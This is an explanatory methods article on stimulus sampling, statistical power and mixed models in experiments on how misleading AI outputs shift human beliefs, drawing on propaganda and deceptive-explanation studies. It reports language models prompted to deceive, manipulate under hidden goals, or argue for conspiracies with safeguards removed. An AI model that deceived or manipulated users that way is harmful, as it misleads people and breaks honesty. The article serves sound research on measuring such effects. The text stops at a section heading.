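# Stimulus sampling and statistical power in experiments on misleading AI outputs

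## What these experiments measure, and why answers vary as well as people

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give people false or slanted information, either by mistake or because someone instructed them to. In a growing number of experiments, researchers recruit participants, usually online, show them text from an AI system or let them chat with one, and measure how far their beliefs move away from the truth. The results support general claims, for instance that AI explanations make people believe false headlines. Developers have begun to publish such results when they release a model.

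A claim of that kind covers people who never took part and AI output that no participant saw. The experiment therefore needs a decent sample of both, but many experiments have a decent sample only of people. The remedy, which psychologists call stimulus sampling, is to use many instances of a category of material so that a result does not depend on the peculiarities of one or a few.

### The standard experiment

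In these experiments, a participant rates how true a claim is, reads an answer (a single AI output, such as a reply, an explanation or an article), and rates the claim again. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple version of this design. Each participant rated 20 statements on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI system gave feedback that was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, and the participant could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3.

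Most newer experiments record answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and use a conversation instead of a single text. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had people rate a statement such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", discuss a related personal question with a chatbot for five to ten turns, and rate the statement again. The researchers chose a continuous slider because it detects changes too small to register on a scale with a few steps.

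Ratings can also change between the first and second measurement for reasons other than the AI output. People reconsider, drift towards the middle of the scale, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a comparison condition, where they see an accurate answer, no answer, or something irrelevant. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of such beliefs, and its comparison group debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The belief shift is the difference between conditions in how much ratings change. If belief in a false claim rises by 8 points after a misleading answer and by 2 points after a chat about pets, the shift is 6 points.

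The choice of comparison changes what a measured shift means. Suppose a misleading answer moves people 5 points away from the truth and an accurate one moves them 5 points towards it. Measured against the accurate answer, the shift is 10 points, but half of that is the benefit of good information. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their comparison group information cards that favoured one side, so their result measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading material. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had every group hold a relevant conversation and measured the shift as the change from before it to after it. Earlier work with the same set-up had found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated.

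### Why people differ

The same kind of output changes some people's beliefs a lot and others' not at all. When a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory in the first study by Costello and colleagues, 7% of participants moved at least 40 points towards believing it, about three times the average shift.

Prior knowledge may explain some of the differences between people, though it does not always protect them. Danry and colleagues found that people who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation, possibly because they overrated what they knew. Trust also matters, at least when the assistant has earned it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant with a helpful record moved confidence towards a false answer by 49 percentage points, and one with a mixed record by 25. People also learn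 during an experiment. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants who kept the right answer despite a model's wrong one followed the model less often afterwards.

Trust measured by questionnaire is a weaker predictor of how much people are swayed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither trust in language models nor familiarity with them changed how far a model's political views moved people. In the headline experiment, more trusting participants were more susceptible to deceptive verdicts given without an explanation, but trust made no detectable difference to the additional effect of an explanation. A general attitude to AI is probably different from a recent memory of a particular assistant being right.

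Differences between people are not a problem for the method, because researchers expect them and recruit enough participants for them to average out.

### Why answers differ

Researchers less often give the answers the same treatment, although there are just as many reasons for answers to differ.

An answer's effect can depend on its topic. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot could raise belief in conspiracy theories on many subjects, but by different amounts on each. The effect can also depend on the quality of the false argument. Danry and colleagues sorted their deceptive explanations by whether each one, if true, would establish its verdict. People believed false headlines less after reading explanations that failed this test than after reading explanations that passed. For true headlines, the study did not detect a difference. Wording may matter even when the facts stay the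 same. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of wording, using fact-checking answers that were always correct but varied in detail and in how confident they sounded.

Answers also vary by chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random. The same question asked twice yields two different texts. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked each of two models the same 15 questions about bird flu 30 times. They scored how close the replies were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and got averages between 0.93 and 0.97. These averages are reassuring, but two texts whose numerical representations have nothing in common would still score 0.5 on this rescaled measure. Two replies to one question also share most of their subject matter,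 whether or not one of them contains a false detail.

The details of a reply vary when the same question is repeated. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, submitted 50 patients' questions three times each. When GPT-5.4 answered the same question repeatedly through the same channel, any two replies shared only about 17 to 18% of their cited web pages, while the medical concepts they mentioned overlapped by around 62%. So the gist of a reply is fairly stable, and chance is probably a smaller source of variation than topic. But a misleading reply can be persuasive because of one invented figure or source, which may not appear in the next run.

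Psychologists met this problem long before chatbots. In their 1999 article *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl looked at research on whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. Some studies found that they did, some found no difference, and some found the reverse. These studies usually filmed one child and one adult (occasionally two) reading the same script. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Wells and Windschitl therefore describe a study that compares one particular child with one particular adult as having a sample size of one, however many jurors take part.

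They make an exception for material that appears in every condition. Its quirks cannot explain a difference between conditions, though they may still limit how far the result generalises. A headline in Danry and colleagues' experiment fits this exception, because people see the same headline with honest and with deceptive feedback. The explanations do not, because a misleading explanation and an accurate one are different texts, which may differ in vividness or tone as well as in truth. With only one of each, nobody can tell which difference caused the effect.

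### Fixed and random, crossed and nested

Statisticians call anything that varies across an experiment a factor, and they call its values levels. Condition is a factor with levels such as "misleading" and "accurate". Participant is also a factor, with one level for each person.

A factor is fixed if the conclusion covers only the levels tested, as is nearly always true of condition. A factor is random if the tested levels stand in for a larger population to which the conclusion extends. Participants are the standard example, because researchers want to draw conclusions about more than these 589 people. Answers can be either. A researcher who wants to know what one viral article does to readers should treat it as fixed, while one who wants to know what AI-written articles do in general has to treat articles as random. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) took the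 second approach, letting the persuasive effect vary across individual messages, models and political issues.

Factors can also be either crossed or nested. Two factors are crossed when every level of one is combined with every level of the other, as when every participant reads every answer. One factor is nested within another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. If 400 people read only the first answer and another 400 read only the second, participants are nested within answers. In a free conversation, answers are nested within participants, because each participant gets a text that nobody else will see.

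Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain how to analyse each of these arrangements. They warn that psychologists often average over the material, or ignore it, and then use the familiar tests that treat only participants as a sample. Effects found this way may well vanish with a new set of words, faces or therapists.

### Four answers, two intervals

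Suppose a researcher tests four misleading answers from one AI system. Each goes to a different group of 400 people, and the belief shifts are 12, 9, 1 and −2 points. The average is 5. Within each group, individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25, which means roughly that one person's shift typically lies 25 points from the group's average. (To keep the arithmetic short, the four numbers are already net of a comparison group, whose own uncertainty the example ignores.)

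How precise is the average of 5? The standard error measures this. It is the typical amount by which an average would differ from the true value if someone repeated the study with a new sample, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Counting the 1,600 ratings as the sample gives

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{1600}} \approx 0.6.$$

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With a large sample, it extends about two standard errors either side of the average, here from about 3.8 to 6.2. By this calculation, there is clearly an effect.

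Now count the four answers as the sample. The data are just 12, 9, 1 and −2, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the standard error is

$$\frac{6.6}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 3.3.$$

Four values also give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors each way. It runs from about −5.5 to 15.5, which includes zero.

Both calculations are correct. The narrow interval estimates how far *these four answers* would move other people, on average, while the wide one estimates how far *other answers of the same kind* would move people. It is a mistake to use the narrow interval to support a conclusion about other answers.

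More participants would not help much. With 4,000 people per answer instead of 400, the first standard error would fall to 0.2, but the second would stay at about 3.2. This is because almost all the spread between 12 and −2 comes from real differences between the answers, which a larger sample would measure more precisely but not reduce.

The mismatch can also raise the false positive rate, the share of studies that would find a statistically significant effect where none exists, far above the 5% that researchers conventionally set. If answers from this system shifted belief by zero on average, but individual answers varied in their effects as much as these four do, a researcher who drew four at random and counted only the ratings would report a significant average effect, in one direction or the other, about 70% of the time.

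Power is the probability that a study gives a statistically significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. It, too, depends on the number of answers as well as the number of people. In practice, researchers fit a mixed model rather than averaging by hand as above. A mixed model is a regression that estimates average effects together with the variation between participants and between items. An item is one question, headline or topic with the answers written for it.

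Despite the wide interval, the researcher can say with confidence that this system has produced at least one answer that misleads people. The first answer alone shifted belief by 12 points with a standard error of 1.25, so its interval runs from about 9.5 to 14.5. The data are not enough to conclude that the system's misleading answers shift belief on average.

### Which answers does the claim cover?

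A researcher who generalizes to "other answers of the same kind" has to specify which population of answers that means, because the right sample depends on it. The two most common populations are the replies one model gives to ordinary questions and the worst replies someone can make it give.

For ordinary replies, the natural sample is a set of real questions with whatever the model returns, including dull and harmless replies. But researchers usually collect replies through a programming interface, while the public uses an app, and Pu and colleagues found that the same model answered differently in the two. GPT-5.3's replies averaged 377 words in the ChatGPT app and 268 through the interface. With GPT-5.4, several differences in style were reversed, so no fixed correction can account for the difference between the app and the interface.

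A researcher who wants to study the worst replies has to search for them. Danry and colleagues wanted to see deceptive explanations "at their best", so they had GPT-3 write several explanations per headline and kept those that ranked highest on an automatic filter and fitted the design. Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points. When they used the ordinary version and told it to argue only with accurate information, the rise was about 4.6 points. The two figures are compatible because they come from different populations of answers.

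The only dependable way to find the most misleading answers is to test them on people, because reading them is not enough. Akbulut and colleagues compared a model told to use manipulative tactics with one that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and found that how often a model used the tactics did not reliably predict how far it swayed people. Shen and colleagues found that automated ratings of manipulation did not track belief shifts. The answers that score highest in a first test need a second test on new participants, since luck usually accounts for part of a top score.

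Wells and Windschitl concede that it is often difficult or impossible to define a population of material and draw from it at random. They ask only for a reasoned case that the chosen material is typical of its category. For the four answers above, that case would have to start with how the researcher obtained them. If they were the first four replies to four ordinary questions, the wide interval is a fair but not very informative guide to the system's ordinary behaviour. If the researcher picked them as the most persuasive of a hundred, neither interval is evidence of what an ordinary user would read.

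## Six propaganda articles: what a few chosen texts can and cannot show

In December 2021, a team from Georgetown and Stanford had 8,221 American adults read short propaganda articles in an online survey. Some articles came from real covert campaigns, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the others. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3's articles changed stated beliefs almost as much as those from the real campaigns. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The design is still instructive because it combines thousands of participants with only six topics.

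### How the researchers obtained the texts

The team began with six articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had exposed as part of covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They summed up each article's main point in a thesis statement. One thesis was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had promised money for the wall on the Mexican border. Several of the theses were false or debatable.

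To produce the AI versions, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded only drafts that were much shorter or longer than the human articles. They also produced a second batch with improved prompts, which contained a thesis statement they wrote themselves and example articles in better English.

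Each participant rated four of the six thesis statements without reading anything about them, then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those statements. Ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree" 24.4% of the time without an article, 47.4% after an original article, and 43.5% after a GPT-3 article from the first batch.

### What thousands of participants make precise

Each person read two articles, for a total of 16,442 readings. If these were split evenly among the 42 articles (six originals and 36 by GPT-3), each article had about 390 readers, and its agreement rate had a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging over the 18 articles in the first batch reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. The 19.1-point rise over the no-article condition is therefore certainly not due to who happened to take part. The 3.9-point gap between GPT-3 and the originals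 probably isn't either, since its standard error is about 1.2 points.

These standard errors measure how much the results would vary if new people read the same texts. Goldstein and colleagues gave each topic and article its own term in their regression, which makes both fixed factors. Any conclusion about other topics rests on a sample of six topics.

Six topics are probably enough to show that propaganda articles like these raise agreement, but too few to show that human propagandists were better at it than GPT-3. With six values, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, so the interval around the 19.1-point rise would exclude zero if the rise's standard deviation across topics was below about 18 points. That limit is generous, and nearly all the GPT-3 articles raised agreement a good deal, so the finding probably extends to other topics of this sort. The interval around the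 3.9-point gap between GPT-3 and the originals would exclude zero only if the gap's standard deviation across topics was below 3.7 points, and the limited number of readers would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 3. The gap also seems to have varied a lot. On most topics GPT-3 did about as well as the original, but one of its articles on Syrian oil and two on the border wall did significantly worse.

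### The by-participant test, the by-item test and min F′

Language researchers ran into this problem in the 1960s. In *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, on the blog Psychological Statistics, Thom Baguley credits Coleman with raising it in the 1964 article *Generalizing to a language population*. Suppose people in an experiment recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The usual test treats the people as a sample but the 40 words as if they were the whole language. Clark's 1973 article *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* made this objection famous. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise his argument that words, like people, have idiosyncrasies. A hundred responses to one word are therefore not a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

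The tests in this debate use a statistic called F, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. A larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference. In the by-participant test, which gives F₁, the researcher averages each person's responses over the items in each condition and checks whether the difference is consistent across people. In the by-item test, which gives F₂, the researcher averages each item's responses over the people and checks whether the difference is consistent across items.

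Many researchers responded to Clark by running both tests and trusting a result if both were significant. That was not what he had proposed, and it does not solve the problem, because each test averages away the variation that the other one measures. Clark proposed to combine them in a single statistic:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 \times F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

The formula is easier to understand upside down. The reciprocal of an F is the amount of noise relative to the effect, and the reciprocal of min F′ is 1/F₁ + 1/F₂, the noise from people plus the noise from items. Suppose 30 participants respond to 20 items, each item appears in both conditions, and the tests give F₁ = 6 and F₂ = 5. Both are significant, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) But min F′ is 30/11, or about 2.7. To find its p-value, the researcher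 also needs its degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data the noise estimate uses:

$$df = \frac{(F_1 + F_2)^2}{F_1^2/n_2 + F_2^2/n_1}.$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the degrees of freedom for the noise in the two separate tests, 29 and 19 in this example. The formula gives about 44, and the p-value is about 0.11, so the effect is not significant in the combined test even though it was significant in both separate tests.

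The "min" means that the statistic is a lower bound on a more exact one, F′. Noise that comes from neither people nor items enters both F₁ and F₂, so adding their reciprocals counts that noise twice.

Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) give a real example from a study of whether earlier exposure to a sentence, or to one with a similar structure, changes how grammatical a sentence seems. One of the effects, the difference between identical and similar sentences, was significant by participants and nearly significant by items, but its p-value with min F′ was 0.195.

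Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and counted the false positives. In extreme cases, using only the by-participant or only the by-item test produced at least ten times as many as it should. At the usual 5% threshold, that means at least half of such experiments would report an effect that does not exist. Requiring both tests to be significant still produced too many false positives, while min F′ was too conservative when items varied little. Barr and colleagues found the same weaknesses in their own simulations. The *Journal of Memory and Language* made reporting min F′ a standard for a while but never required it to be significant, and researchers normally relied on the two separate tests until mixed models offered a better alternative.

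### When matching makes the correction unnecessary

In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999), Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen agreed that the two-test rule had no foundation. But they argued that the ordinary by-participant test is correct on its own in the many experiments where the researcher controls the differences between items by matching or counterbalancing.

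A researcher matches items by picking pairs that are alike in everything relevant except the feature under study, such as nouns and verbs of equal length and familiarity. The researcher counterbalances items by showing each one in one condition to half the participants and in the other condition to the rest. An item that is unusually easy to believe then raises the ratings in both conditions equally.

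The propaganda experiment used a form of matching. GPT-3's articles covered the same six topics as the human propagandists' articles and, with a few lapses, made the same points, so neither set argued for easier claims. The articles were also similar in length.

Matching still leaves two problems. First, Baguley points out that any design that restricts the pool of material also restricts the conclusion to that pool. Second, counterbalancing evens out differences in how believable the items are to begin with, but not differences in how strongly a misleading answer works on each item. Differences in the strength of the effect are often the larger worry in experiments on misleading AI outputs, because the misleading text is itself the treatment. A researcher who counterbalances 4 headlines has a fair comparison on those 4 but learns little about the effect on other headlines.

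### When a text's peculiarities do the work

Results from a single text generalise badly, and they may also come from an accidental difference between that text and the comparison text, which psychologists call a confound. Wells and Windschitl thought earlier researchers had paid too little attention to this risk.

The propaganda experiment used only one human-written article per topic, and these articles contained typos and grammatical errors, possibly because the writers were not native speakers of English. The experiment therefore compared GPT-3 with six particular articles in rather clumsy English, and better writers might have beaten it comfortably. The second batch of GPT-3 articles, generated from improved prompts, reached 46.4% agreement, close to the human articles' 47.4%. Because the researchers improved the English and clarified the thesis at the same time, it is impossible to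 tell which made the difference.

Some articles also failed because they did not make the claim in the thesis statement. A reader who checked the first batch found 2 such articles among the 18. Leaving them out raised average agreement from 43.5% to 45.6%. Since every topic had equal weight, those two must have scored about 19 points below the other articles on their topics. That gap is as large as the average effect of reading a GPT-3 article, so articles that did not state the thesis seem to have had almost no effect.

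This pattern fits persuasion, but it could also arise if people with no strong views simply went along with what they had just read. Stafford, in a review also titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, notes that participants in the comparison condition read nothing, while the others read an article that asserted X and then answered a question about whether X was true. Adding more articles would not help, because any article that asserts X raises the same problem. Separating the two explanations requires a different comparison or a second measurement some weeks later.

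Confounds that belong to one text are easy to miss, even for people who know about them. Wells and Windschitl e-mailed psychologists and psychology students a description of an invented study in which a male and a female accomplice asked strangers across the United States for directions. The man got directions 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the invented researcher concluded that the gender of the person asking makes a difference. The accomplices had no names in one version of the e-mail and were called Frank Miller and Judy Tendore in the other. Wells and Windschitl asked the recipients whether the study had any flaws.

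Of the 226 people who replied, 48 were faculty members. Only about 8% of the faculty objected that the study had used just one man and one woman when the accomplices had no names, but 63% did when they were called Frank and Judy. Among graduate students the figure rose from under 10% to 46%, and among undergraduates from zero to 8%. Both versions gave the same information, so most of the faculty evidently understood the problem but did not think of it when the description used general categories.

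Describing a result by the specific texts tested is useful for AI experiments too. "GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than foreign propagandists" sounds like a general fact. If the result is described instead as "two of GPT-3's three articles about the border wall did badly," most readers will want to see other articles.

The psychologists who spotted the flaw rarely said how many more accomplices they wanted, but those who did usually asked for one or two, which is too few. Wells and Windschitl work through a case with two child witnesses and two adult witnesses, drawn from populations that are equally credible on average. There is a one-in-three chance that both witnesses in one group will seem more credible than both in the other, and with enough jurors the difference will be statistically significant.

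An experiment can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In an example with one witness per group and a 50% overlap between the two groups' credibility, Wells and Windschitl calculate a 10.7% chance that the witness from the less credible group is the more credible of the two. With a 71% overlap, the chance is nearly 23%. Recruiting more participants makes a significant result in the wrong direction more likely.

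### Choosing texts because they work

The errors discussed so far come from an unlucky choice of texts or from peculiar texts. A researcher can also choose texts for their effect, which produces an error that no significance test will detect.

Suppose a researcher has 40 misleading answers. Their true effects on belief average 0, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so some mislead people and others backfire. The researcher runs a small pilot study, whose scores correlate 0.5 with the true effects, and keeps the four answers that score best. The top four of 40 values from a bell-shaped distribution lie on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is 0.5, half of that advantage is real:

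$$1.7 \times 0.5 \times 8 \approx 7.$$

The chosen four shift belief by about 7 points on average, although the 40 answers together shift it by nothing.

The pilot scores would be even higher. If they consist of the true effect plus random error, a correlation of 0.5 means that their standard deviation is 16, and the four winners would average about 27 points. A second test on new participants removes the luck and lowers the estimate from 27 to 7. The estimate stays above 0 because the four answers really are more misleading than the rest.

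Choosing more texts in the same way makes the error harder to notice. With only four answers, an interval that treats answers as the sample is so wide that it would usually include zero. If the researcher instead starts with 200 answers and keeps the best 20, the average is again about 7 points, but the interval runs from roughly 4 to 10. A reader who saw this clear result from a proper analysis of 20 answers would still be wrong to conclude anything about the typical answer.

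Goldstein and colleagues did something similar with the batch of GPT-3 articles from improved prompts, keeping only the one that had performed best on each topic. Agreement for these six was 52.7%, against 47.4% for the originals. Stafford dismisses the comparison because dropping the weaker articles is bound to raise the average.

Choosing the best article on each topic had to raise the average, but luck probably accounts for only a small part of the increase. If the three articles on a topic were equally persuasive and each had 390 readers, the best would beat the average by about 2 percentage points through chance alone. The actual rise was 6.3 points, so the articles probably did differ, and new readers would still find the chosen six more persuasive than average. The 52.7% figure is a reasonable estimate of what a propagandist who can test articles on a few hundred people might achieve.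 It is a poor basis for ranking machines against humans, mainly because the best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic was compared with a single human-written one.

Random selection avoids the problem because nobody's opinion of which articles look persuasive affects the choice. In *Generative propaganda*, a later study of a real state-backed disinformation site, the researchers randomly selected articles from before and after the site switched to AI tools. They used only articles on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to keep the topic constant. The sample is fair, but the conclusions cover only one site's articles on one war.

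### Repeating a study with the same texts

Scientists usually check a surprising result by repeating the experiment, but if they reuse the original texts, they also repeat whatever was odd about them. The four answers chosen from 40 would produce a shift of about 7 points in every repeat, and with 1,600 participants each time, the estimates would rarely differ by more than 2 points. That consistency would look convincing, but four answers drawn at random from the same 40 could easily give an average shift anywhere between −8 and 8 points.

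Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that a replication needs a new but comparable sample of material, often a larger one, just as it needs new people. It can keep the original texts if it adds others. They cite as a warning the "risky shift", the once-popular finding that groups make riskier decisions than individuals do. Nearly all the research on it used a single set of decision problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

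Anyone could use a current model to write 18 new articles on the six propaganda topics within minutes. Testing these articles would show how much the wording matters, but they would still make the same six claims about drones, sanctions, Syria and the wall. A replication meant to support a statement about propaganda in general would need other claims, which somebody would have to find and check.

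### What six articles do establish

One text is enough to prove that an effect is possible, as with the 12-point answer in the earlier example. Baguley notes that one text can also refute a universal claim, such as a developer's statement that its model's answers never mislead people.

Goldstein and colleagues mostly asked a question of this kind. In a policy brief accompanying the paper, they say they wanted to find out whether foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda, and they answer yes. Six topics and 18 articles are ample for that, provided one accepts agreement straight after reading as a measure of persuasion. It doesn't matter that the topics were few or hand-picked, since a propagandist would pick topics too.

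The brief goes further and states that governments could use language models to create propaganda that remains persuasive across demographic groups, geographical areas and political ideologies. The large sample of participants supports part of this claim, because the effect was similar in all the groups of Americans that the researchers compared. But every participant was American, and nearly all of the six claims were about US foreign policy in distant places, on which many people probably had no firm opinion beforehand. Goldstein and colleagues suggest testing topics that differ in how much they matter to people and how much people already know about them. An article on abortion or local schools might be much less persuasive, and testing another 8,000 readers on the same six topics would not show whether that is true.

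## Twenty-eight headlines with deceptive explanations: how to treat items as random

The experiment by Danry and colleagues used 28 headlines, compared with six topics in the propaganda study. Each headline came with an honest explanation for some participants and a deceptive one for others, so a mixed model can estimate how much the effect of deception varies across headlines.

The study has two versions. The preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,192 participants, about half of whom rated news headlines while the rest rated trivia statements. The version published in 2025 focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines, each of whom rated 20, for a total of 11,780 ratings. The main estimates for headlines are the same in both versions.

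### From 400 drafts to 56 explanations

The researchers started with 40 headlines. They showed GPT-3 a dozen sample explanations from a dataset of published fact-checks, then had it complete "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". For a false headline, the first opening leads to a deceptive explanation and the second to an honest one. They generated five of each per headline, for a total of 400 drafts.

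An automatic ranking favoured drafts that were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. The researchers fact-checked the top-ranked drafts and judged whether each one, if true, would establish its verdict. They dropped explanations whose accuracy did not fit the design, then discarded others at random until they had roughly equal numbers with valid and invalid logic. This left 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. For the false headline "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", the deceptive explanation described a photo of the execution. For a true headline about Joe Biden visiting US troops in Poland, it was that he had never visited them.

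The explanations that survived the automatic filter are more relevant and coherent than GPT-3's typical output. Danry and colleagues argue that such a filter has no selection bias, but it only keeps the researchers' taste out of the ranking. The ranking used features of the text and not its effect on readers, so it did not inflate the results in the way that picking the winners of a pilot study would. About half of the 28 deceptive explanations also had invalid logic, and a propagandist who tested drafts on real readers could probably produce more persuasive ones.

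The headlines also come from a narrow population. Most of the true ones are routine American political news from around spring 2022, about Biden, the Supreme Court or the war in Ukraine, while many of the false ones are lurid.

### What participants believed afterwards

The coefficients in the published regression tables give these average final ratings on the five-point scale, for people who saw only a verdict and for people who also saw an explanation:

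| | Honest verdict only | Deceptive verdict only | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 2.61 | 3.77 | 2.36 |

Compared with honest explanations, deceptive ones raised belief in false headlines by 1.03 points (about 26 on a 0-to-100 scale) and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.41 points (about 35). After deceptive explanations, people believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

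Most of the effect on belief came from the verdict alone. Without any explanation, belief already differed by 0.71 points between deceptive and honest feedback for false headlines and by 1.01 points for true ones. Adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict moved belief by only another 0.25 points for each kind of headline, or about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

The effect of deceptive verdicts on true headlines is −1.01, which is their effect on false headlines (0.71) plus the interaction term (−1.72). The paper's text gives that effect as −1.72, but this number is the interaction term, the effect on true headlines minus the effect on false ones.

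Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, moving ratings further from where they started by an extra 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This comparison is somewhat biased against honest explanations, because someone who already doubts that Dick Cheney was hanged at Guantánamo has much less room to move towards the truth than away from it.

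The preprint's central finding is the extra power of explanations, which may not extend even to the trivia statements in the same experiment. For false headlines, explanations widened the gap between deceptive and honest feedback by 0.32 points (from 0.71 to 1.03). For false trivia statements, they widened it by 0.01. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need more convincing about news because more is at stake. The difference could also be chance, since the standard errors of the two increases (0.12 and 0.15) are too large to establish that headlines and trivia differ.

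### Which standard errors did the researchers use?

The methods sections of both versions describe ordinary regression with independent errors, which would treat the 11,780 ratings as separate pieces of evidence even though they come from 589 people and 28 headlines. But the captions of the regression tables mention "robust standard errors clustered at the participant and headline levels".

The numbers agree with the captions. In the group that saw explanations, 2,336 ratings were of false headlines, about half of them after a deceptive explanation. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.12 around the regression's predictions, so the ordinary standard error of the 1.03-point effect would be

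$$1.12 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1168} + \frac{1}{1168}} \approx 0.05.$$

The published figure is 0.14. The same calculation for other comparisons gives a similar picture:

| Comparison (1–5 scale) | Estimate | Ordinary standard error (calculated) | Clustered standard error (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive vs honest explanation, false headlines | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Deceptive vs honest verdict, false headlines | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
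| Extra effect of deception when there is an explanation, false headlines | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| True vs false headlines, honest explanations | 2.16 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The regressions in the tables account for repeated headlines. Danry and colleagues do not state how they calculated the 95% intervals in their figures, so those intervals may or may not account for them.

Clustering changes the standard errors but not the estimates. Ordinary regression assumes that errors, the gaps between actual and predicted ratings, are unrelated and therefore mostly cancel. But if one headline's deceptive explanation is unusually convincing, nearly everyone who reads it will give the headline a higher rating than predicted. The clustered calculation adds up the errors within each headline before squaring them, so the variance fully reflects any shared tendency. It does the same within each participant,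 adds the two resulting variances, and subtracts the variance from treating each rating separately, which would otherwise be counted twice.

An increase from 0.05 to 0.14 is large. Information grows with the square of precision, so those 2,336 ratings are about as informative as 250 or 300 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors are reliable when there are many clusters, but tend to be too small when there are fewer than a few dozen. The false headlines form only 11 clusters. A common precaution is to judge significance as if the data consisted of 11 values. This raises the p-value for the extra effect of explanations on false headlines from the published 0.009 to between 0.02 and 0.03, which is weaker evidence but still significant at the 0.05 level.

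### The mixed model, term by term

A mixed model deals with the same problem by describing where the differences come from. Let *change* be how far participant *p* moves away from the truth on headline *i*, and let *D* be 1 if the explanation was deceptive and 0 if it was honest. Then

$$\text{change}_{pi} = b_0 + b_1 D_{pi} + P_{0p} + P_{1p} D_{pi} + I_{0i} + I_{1i} D_{pi} + e_{pi}.$$

- $b_0$ is the average change after an honest explanation.
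- $b_1$ is the average additional change when the explanation is deceptive. This is the belief shift the researcher wants to know.
- $P_{0p}$ is the participant intercept. Some people drift away from the truth more than others whatever they read.
- $P_{1p}$ is the participant slope. Deception works better on some people than on others.
- $I_{0i}$ is the item intercept. Ratings of some headlines move more than others under both kinds of explanation.
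- $I_{1i}$ is the item slope. Deception works better on some headlines than on others.
- $e_{pi}$ is the residual, everything else that affected this one rating.

Suppose that, on a 0–100 scale, honest explanations move ratings 6 points towards the truth on average ($b_0 = -6$) and deception shifts them 14 points the other way ($b_1 = 14$). One participant's ratings move 5 points further from the truth than average, but deception affects this person 8 points less. Ratings of one headline move 3 points less in that direction than average, but its deceptive explanation is 12 points more effective. With a residual of 6, this participant's rating of this headline after the deceptive explanation moves −6 + 14 + 5 − 8 − 3 + 12 + 6 = 20 points away from the truth.

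The model does not treat the individual *P* and *I* values as facts to report. It treats them as draws from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero and estimates how wide those distributions are. That is what it means in practice to treat participants and items as random factors. (Nobody drew the 28 headlines from a hat, of course, and some psychologists object to the model for that reason.)

### Why the item slope matters most

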